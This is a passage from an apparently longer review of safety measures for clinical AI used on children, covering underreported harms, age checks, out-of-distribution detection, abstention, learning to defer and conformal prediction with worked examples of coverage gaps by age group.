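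Errors may also go unreported for reasons that arise before anyone reaches the form. A doctor who misses a child's pneumonia after the software did may regard the error as an ordinary misreading. The patient may go to another hospital, where nobody knows that software was involved. Families and staff may expect very old patients to decline, so a late diagnosis can go uninvestigated. A hospital that uses an adult product on children against its label may not want to publicise the result. Laborie and colleagues raise a similar concern that companies or others may hold unfavourable research results they haven't published.

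A short calculation shows how little an absence of reports can prove. If *n* patients use a product and nobody reports a harm, the highest rate of harm that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is roughly:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / (n × d)

Here *d* is the chance that a harm leads to a report. Suppose a hospital has used a product on 3,000 children and received no reports of harm. If every harm would be reported, the rate of harm is probably below 0.1%. If only one harm in 50 would be, the rate could be as high as 5%, or 150 children. For most clinical AI nobody knows *d*, and for adult products used on children nobody seems to know *n*, the number of children, either.

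A product that injured many children in an obvious way would probably have produced reports by now, so the lack of reports is some evidence against such injuries. It is very weak evidence against delays and missed findings. Weak reporting also doesn't show that harm is common, since doctors may be overruling most of the errors, or hospitals may be keeping adult software away from children as the labels require.

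Better records would help tell these explanations apart. *AI Implementation in Pediatric Radiology for Patient Safety*, a joint statement by several professional societies, includes surveillance after sale among its four main subjects. A hospital would need to record each patient's age, whether the software ran, what it reported, when a doctor read the scan and the eventual diagnosis. Without a record of whether the software ran, a child's scan that it cleared looks the same as one it never examined.

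## Experiments with designs that fail safely

A hospital can put several checks between an adult-trained model and the doctor, so that one may stop an X-ray that another lets through. The table shows three of these checks applied to the chest X-ray of the healthy four-month-old Korean girl, which scored 88% on software intended for patients aged 19 and over.

| Check | Rule | The girl's film | Children's films that could get through |
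|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Run only on patients aged 19 or over | Stopped | Those with a missing or wrong age |
| Unfamiliarity | Withhold the output if an OOD detector flags the film | Probably stopped | Teenagers' films, which look much like adults' |
| Confidence | Withhold scores close to the cut-off of 15% | Let through | Confident mistakes |

When a check stops a film, a radiologist usually reads it without AI output. For some tasks, the hospital could instead use a model trained on children or an age-specific rule, such as the newborn limit for heart size, if somebody has tested it on children of that age. Human reading may be a weak fallback in a small hospital at night, where the film might go to a junior doctor who has rarely seen an infant's thymus.

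The age check is the easiest of the three to add. *Bringing AI to the clinic* describes a hospital platform, IMAGR, that could include a minimum age among its existing checks. When a radiographer finishes a scan, the platform receives a message, looks up further details in the image archive and verifies that the images suit a given program before running it.

Using an out-of-distribution detector alone to find children would be inefficient. If children are 4% of patients and the detector wrongly flags 5% of adults, it withholds the output for more adults than there are children. The detector is useful for catching differences that nobody wrote a rule for. The sepsis model COMPOSER, described in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, has one built in. It compares each patient with two reference sets from its training data, one of septic and one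 of non-septic patients, and gives no score if the patient fits neither.

### Missing and wrong ages

Hospitals store scans in a format called DICOM, whose header lists details such as the patient's age. *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning* warns that staff may fill in these fields wrongly or leave them blank. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that the view description field identified a view for only 56.5% of 22,274 films, and that 2.9% of those entries would have caused a side view to be treated as frontal. Ages are probably more reliable, since scanners usually copy them from the patient's registration.

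DICOM writes an age as three digits and a letter for days, weeks, months or years, so a program that ignored the letter would read a 45-day-old baby as a 45-year-old. Calculating the age from the birth and scan dates avoids this error.

A film can also carry another patient's details. *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* cites a rate of 0.075% at one hospital, or 75 films in 100,000. If 4% of the films come from children and the mix-ups are random, about three of those 75 would be children's films under an adult's name. Comparing the header with a patient database, as the ultrasound archive *OSPACS* does, catches typing errors but would miss a misfiled film whose header and database entry both belonged to the wrong patient.

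If the header has no age, the system should look in the health record, then ask the staff, and withhold its output if it still has no answer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) argues that evaluations of medical language models should distinguish asking for missing information from passing the case to a clinician, because many tests count both as abstention. Asking for a missing age takes seconds, while passing every such case to a clinician would add needless work.

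Software can also estimate age from the image. *A practical artificial intelligence framework for legal age estimation* (2026) does this from CT scans of the collarbones. In one example, the estimate is 20.5 years and the lower end of an 80% interval is 18.41, so the person counts as an adult. The model tends to overestimate the age of younger people, which is dangerous here because a child could be mistaken for an adult. An estimate like this could be useful for flagging a supposed adult whose scan looks like a child's, but it shouldn't overrule a record that gives a child's age.

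### How doctors respond to a withheld answer

Staff in at least two hospitals reportedly took the lack of a flag on a child's scan to mean that the software had found nothing. A clear message, such as "not analysed: patient is 4 months old", should prevent that mistake, but doctors may still behave differently than they would without the software.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 US clinicians. Each chose treatments for nine written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, which pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can all cause. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of a model's predictions and 134 to see a version that replaced the wrong ones with the message "the model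 defers to you". This version also withheld a few correct predictions, since no real system would pick out the wrong ones perfectly. The table covers the decisions on which the model was wrong or withheld its prediction.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |

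Withholding predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatment but did not reduce the extra undertreatment. Clinicians left about 11 more in every 100 treatable conditions untreated than they did without AI, even though each had ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction could mean either answer. Undertreatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used such tools before and by 2 among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues treat that comparison as exploratory because the study was too small to compare subgroups formally. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, which could explain the difference.

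All the cases without AI came first, so tiredness may explain some of the difference. The model also withheld only some of its three predictions for each patient, and the ones still on the screen may have drawn attention away from the ones it withheld. An age check withholds every prediction, which could be safer. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier wildlife conservation experiment in which hiding the entire output reduced the harm from wrong predictions.

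Withholding an output can also move a patient back in the reading queue, as radiologists have warned about triage software. A hospital can limit the delay by ranking unanalysed scans by clinical urgency and setting a maximum wait, after which no flagged scan may move ahead of them. Both rules slightly delay the reading of flagged adults' scans.

### Errors and the share of cases answered

Abstention usually works by withholding the predictions a model is least confident about. To measure the benefit, researchers sort the test cases by confidence, keep only the most confident 90% of predictions, then 80%, and so on, and plot the error rate against the share kept. If confidence tracks correctness, the error rate falls as fewer predictions are kept, whereas it stays flat if confidence is uninformative. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow and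 credits Geifman and El-Yaniv with formalising these curves for deep networks in 2017.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* gives one point on such a curve. It tested a model on gut images at an unfamiliar resolution. The model was right on 68.3% of all the images and on 85.2% of the quarter it was most confident about. Specificity rose from 84.5% to 98.5% and sensitivity from 46.1% to 61.1%, so the model still missed about two in five abnormalities in that quarter. A hospital that stopped reviewing those images because the model was 85% accurate on them would miss a lot of disease.

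Designers of models that outline organs or tumours also have to choose how much of the output to withhold. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* points out that withholding single pixels leaves a patchy result that a doctor may find hard to review, while withholding the whole image discards good outlines along with bad ones. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* tested withholding whole cases. Leaving out the 30% of cases in which the model was least confident raised the average Dice score from 0.366 to 0.516 and cut complete failures from 28.8% to 7.2%. More than half of the gain came from dropping 22 cases in which the model had outlined nothing, and these can be identified without a measure of confidence.

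Two-thirds of the withheld tumours were smaller than 5 mL. If the same pattern holds in children, whose organs and lesions are smaller, a rule that doesn't use age could still withhold mostly children's scans.

Under a distribution shift, a good design should answer fewer cases and stay accurate on the ones it does answer. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* tested a system that came fairly close. When the images came from unfamiliar devices, the share of cases it answered fell from 32% to 11.5%, and its accuracy on those cases fell from 97.9% to 93.0%. The system declined more cases, but not enough to keep its error rate on the rest from roughly tripling.

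### Deferring to a clinician

Withholding an uncertain prediction helps only if the next reader does better. A method called learning to defer therefore estimates both error rates and passes on a case *x* when:

chance the model is wrong on *x* > chance the clinician is wrong on *x* + cost of the clinician's time

Suppose the model is wrong on 30% of infants' films like this one, the radiologist is wrong on 15%, and the penalty for deferring is equivalent to 5 points of error. The system defers, because 30 is more than 15 plus 5. If the doctor on duty is instead a junior who is wrong on 35% of such films, the system doesn't defer. Neither the model nor the junior doctor is good enough in that case, and the film should go to a children's radiologist. *MPD²-Router* (2026), a design for glaucoma screening, chooses among several experts in this way and considers only those who are available.

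Learning to defer usually assigns each case to either the model or a clinician. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, added a third option, giving the clinician the case along with the model's prediction. They report that this outperformed the clinician alone, the model alone, clinicians who always saw the prediction, and the usual two-option method. They also describe their study as the first to test learning to defer on real medical images with human readings, so the evidence for learning to defer is still at an early stage.

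Rules that choose whether the model or a radiologist reads a film can fail when patients' ages differ from those in the development data. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) explains that developers fit these rules on data that resemble the patients the system will meet, and that the decisions shift when the disease becomes more or less common. A system developed on adults has no infants' films read by both the model and a radiologist, so it can't estimate either error rate for infants. Its rule may well favor the model for reading a newborn's heart. The system therefore has to check the patient's age before it applies the rule.

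### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and it guarantees how often the set contains the true one. Researchers call this rate coverage. (Confusingly, papers on abstention use the same word for the share of cases answered.) Early versions had to retrain the model for every possible answer for every new patient, according to the review *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*. The split version, now common, trains it once:

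1. Keep back *n* labelled patients whom the developer didn't use in training, called the calibration set.
2. Give each of them a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true answer. A high score means a bad miss.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new patient, include every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

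With 99 calibration patients and α at 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, say 0.70. If the model gives a new film a 60% chance of pneumonia, "pneumonia" scores 0.40 and "no pneumonia" scores 0.60. Both are below 0.70, so the set contains both answers and the film goes to a doctor. At 88%, the scores are 0.12 and 0.88, so the set contains only "pneumonia". If the film is from a healthy infant, the method reports this confident mistake as a definite answer.

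A strict threshold can also leave the set empty. The lung cancer study *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* treats an empty set as if it contained both answers. This seems sensible because neither kind of set gives the doctor anything to act on.

The guarantee holds only on average over patients like those in the calibration set. Suppose children are 4% of patients, and the set contains the true answer for 96.9% of adults and 50% of children:

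0.96 × 96.9% + 0.04 × 50% = 95.0%

The system meets its overall coverage target even though its prediction sets omit the correct diagnosis for half the children. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives a similar example with skin colour, where 90% coverage overall could mean 92% in white patients and 62% in the 5% of patients who are black. It also found that, in a collection of skin images, the sets covered ordinary moles too often and every other diagnosis, including melanoma, too rarely.

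### Coverage by age in a heart-attack model

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) measured coverage by age in models that identify people who have had a heart attack. They used 442,067 people's answers to a US telephone survey and set a coverage target of 90%. They then repeated the calibration separately within each combination of sex and age group, a repair called Mondrian calibration.

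| | Ages 18–39 | Ages 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, one threshold for everyone | 99% | 82% |
| Sets with both answers, one threshold | 3.5% | 58.6% |
| Coverage, separate thresholds | 90% | 90% |
| Sets with both answers, separate thresholds | – | 71.2% |
| Empty sets, separate thresholds | 9.5% | – |

The shared threshold gave the weakest protection to the people most likely to have had a heart attack. When it produced a single answer for someone aged 60 or over, that answer was wrong 44% of the time.

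Separate thresholds restored the coverage by giving more of the older people no definite answer, but they don't make the remaining answers reliable. If 71.2% of the prediction sets contain both answers and 10% of all sets omit the correct one, all the omissions are among the 28.8% that contain a single answer, so about a third of those answers are wrong. A doctor who took "90% coverage" to mean that nine in ten definite answers are right would greatly overestimate their accuracy.

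For the youngest group, the separate threshold worked worse than the shared one because it lowered coverage to the target and produced empty sets. Bin Tareaf and colleagues got the best results by keeping the shared threshold for ages 18–39 and using separate ones for everyone else. Their outcome is a self-reported past heart attack, so these results don't show how well the sets would predict a future one.

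### How many children separate calibration needs

Each group needs at least 19 calibration patients for a target of 95%. With 18, the position in step 3 is ⌈19 × 0.95⌉ = 19, but there is no 19th score, so the only safe set contains every possible answer. With 19, the threshold is the highest score.

Nineteen children is a bare minimum for calibration, because the threshold then depends on a single child. In standard theory, coverage for future children would average 95% across many calibration sets of this size, but one set in 20 would give less than about 85%. With 500 children, one set in 20 would give less than about 93%.

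Ordinary calibration sets are too small for this. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, an audit of a skin-lesion model, used about 500 cases. If 4% of a set that size were children, it would include 20 children, perhaps five of them under two.

High coverage of healthy children can also mask low coverage of ill ones. If 10% of children are ill, prediction sets that cover every healthy child but only half of the ill ones still reach 95% coverage among children overall. Calibrating separately for each true diagnosis within each age group addresses this. At that rate of illness, finding 19 ill children requires about 190 children, or 4,750 patients of all ages.

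Recent studies give further reasons for caution with small groups. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), on the course of Alzheimer's disease, found that separate calibration could shrink the predicted range for one rare group to a fifth of the ordinary width while failing to cover those patients' actual outcomes. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), separate calibration raised coverage from 86.7% to 92.5% in the worst-covered of 12 social groups, but the gap between groups widened because coverage also rose in groups where it was already too high.

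*Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses differences in coverage within a group. An age band for everyone under 18 could have 95% coverage overall, but 99% in older children and 83% in the quarter who are under two. The method adjusts the thresholds to reduce such gaps without retraining the model, but the paper also derives a limit on how much any method can reduce them. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) groups patients by whether they have a given measurement, because coverage can fall short for those who don't. That could matter for small children, from whom doctors take fewer blood samples.

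### Calibration data without the right patients

An adult hospital may have no children to calibrate on. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to adapt the threshold to a covariate shift. Each calibration patient gets a weight:

w(x) = how common input x is among the new patients / how common it is in the calibration set

Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration patients are over 80, and the system moves to a ward where half the patients are over 80. Each older patient gets a weight of 5 and each younger one a weight of 0.56, so older patients account for half of the calibration weight. The threshold is the score at which the running total of weight reaches 95% of the overall total, which includes the new patient's own weight.

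For a newborn, the denominator of that fraction is zero if the calibration set has no newborns. The newborn's own weight is then infinite and outweighs everyone else's, so the correct prediction set contains every possible answer, which would at least be a graceful failure. In practice, developers have to estimate the weights, and a finite estimate can produce a definite answer with no guarantee. *KMM-CP* (2026) formally states the condition that any input that can occur in the new group must also be able to occur in the calibration set. Weighting also can't correct concept shift.

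In tests on new groups of patients, coverage can fall far below the guaranteed level. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) built five kidney disease models with a coverage target of 90%. Four met the target on the original data, but coverage was only 21–25% on records from another hospital. Those records came from a small demonstration dataset, so the size of the drop matters more than the exact figures. Coverage for the skin-lesion triage system fell much less, from 90.4% to 84.2%.

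In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic tumours, coverage was 84.7% against a target of 95%, and weighting did not change it. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (2026) had more success with brain recordings. It calibrated predictions for each new patient using the most similar earlier patients, which improved coverage by up to 20%. This method still requires some similar earlier patients.

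Conformal prediction can be useful even when its guarantee fails. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* applied the method to 789 lymphoma samples that differed measurably from the training data. The model alone misclassified 129 of them, and conformal prediction marked 112 of those as uncertain.

### Whether abstention widens the gap between groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstention can widen gaps in accuracy between groups. They trained models on five datasets, including one of 156,848 chest X-rays, and withheld the least confident predictions. Average accuracy rose on all five, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less than the others or lost accuracy. When they kept only the most confident half of a language model's predictions, accuracy rose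 from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group and from 65% to 75% in the worst. The worst group's accuracy fell on photographs of faces, and on the chest X-rays it rose at some confidence thresholds and fell at others.

This happens when a model makes confident mistakes about one group. Suppose a model makes predictions for 100 adults and 100 infants, and a rule withholds every unconfident prediction.

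| | Right: confident / unconfident | Wrong: confident / unconfident | Accuracy if it answers all | Accuracy after abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 80 / 10 | 2 / 8 | 90% | 98% |
| Infants | 20 / 25 | 35 / 20 | 45% | 36% |

Abstaining removes most of the adults' errors but less than half of the infants'. Jones and colleagues proved a general version of this result. It assumes that a group's confidence scores, counted as positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones, follow a symmetrical, roughly bell-shaped distribution. Abstaining then raises the model's accuracy on that group if it started above 50% and lowers it if it started below.

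The chest X-ray groups depended on whether the patient had fluid around the lungs and a device such as a chest tube, and none of the groups in the experiments were based on age. But the objection probably applies to healthy infants too, because adult software makes the same kind of confident mistake when it scores them as ill.

As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained the model to do well in whichever group currently had the highest loss. Abstention then improved accuracy in every group, although small gaps remained on the chest X-rays. Applying this method to age requires enough children in the training data, and a developer who has that data has already solved much of the problem. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested a related step, giving rare conditions more weight in training. The models' probabilities for those conditions improved, but abstention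 did not become consistently more reliable.

*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) presents a method that adjusts a trained model's outputs without retraining it, using only unlabelled patient data. The method can set how often the system abstains in each group and keep its predictions fair between groups. However, fairness is hard to define across ages. Making a system flag the same share of infants and adults would be a mistake if the disease is ten times as common in adults. The method's guarantee on errors also depends on the quality of the original model, which is in doubt for infants.

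*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) later objected that rules based on confidence disadvantage small groups most. Its method decides uncertain cases in a small group by drawing on the larger group around it, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent answer. This may be reasonable where the groups differ by chance. It could harm infants, because the larger group would be older children or adults, whose normal hearts and glands look different.

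An age check avoids the problem Jones and colleagues describe because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. It stops every infant's film, including those the model would get wrong with high confidence. The drawback is that infants get no answers from the model at all.

### The cost of withholding

The extra work created by withholding an output depends on what the software was doing. If a radiologist reads every film anyway, withholding the output adds no reading. Suppose instead the software clears 40% of a hospital's 100,000 films without a radiologist. Excluding the 4,000 children's films would send radiologists the 1,600 it would have cleared, adding about 3% to the 60,000 films they already read. An OOD detector that wrongly flags 5% of the adult films would add about 1,900 more.

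Confidence rules can have far greater drawbacks. The skin-lesion system gave no usable answer for 88.5% of the images from unfamiliar devices. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* simulated a workflow in which radiologists read the uncertain MRI scans and the model handled the rest. This reduced the workload by 20% at one hospital, 10% at another and not at all at a third.

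Withholding too few predictions can also do harm. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, wrong predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 50%. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, software marked scans it classified as normal with high confidence and left uncertain ones to ordinary reading. Radiologists spent less time on the scans marked normal. That is the intended benefit, but if a model trained on adults wrongly marked a child's film normal, a radiologist might hurry over a film that needed more attention. Muringathuparambil and colleagues note that false reassurance can delay care and that false alarms can lead to needless antibiotics, repeat scans and radiation.

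The strongest argument against a strict age limit is that some adult products help children. In the ACCESS trial, far more young people completed an eye examination with adult software than with a referral to a specialist, and enforcing the software's label would have excluded them all. Adult software for detecting bleeding in the brain also did well in patients aged 6 to 17. Rollan-Martinez-Herrera and colleagues argue that networks trained on adults are worth considering because data on children are scarce. Their pneumonia model might well be better than nothing in a clinic without a radiologist, though not in a children's hospital.

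A hospital can therefore set the age limit where its evidence ends, perhaps at six for one product and 19 for another, instead of treating all children alike. It can also keep running the software silently on the children's films. If it takes 4,000 children's films a year and 10% show disease, one year would give it about 400 films with disease to test whether the limit could be lowered.
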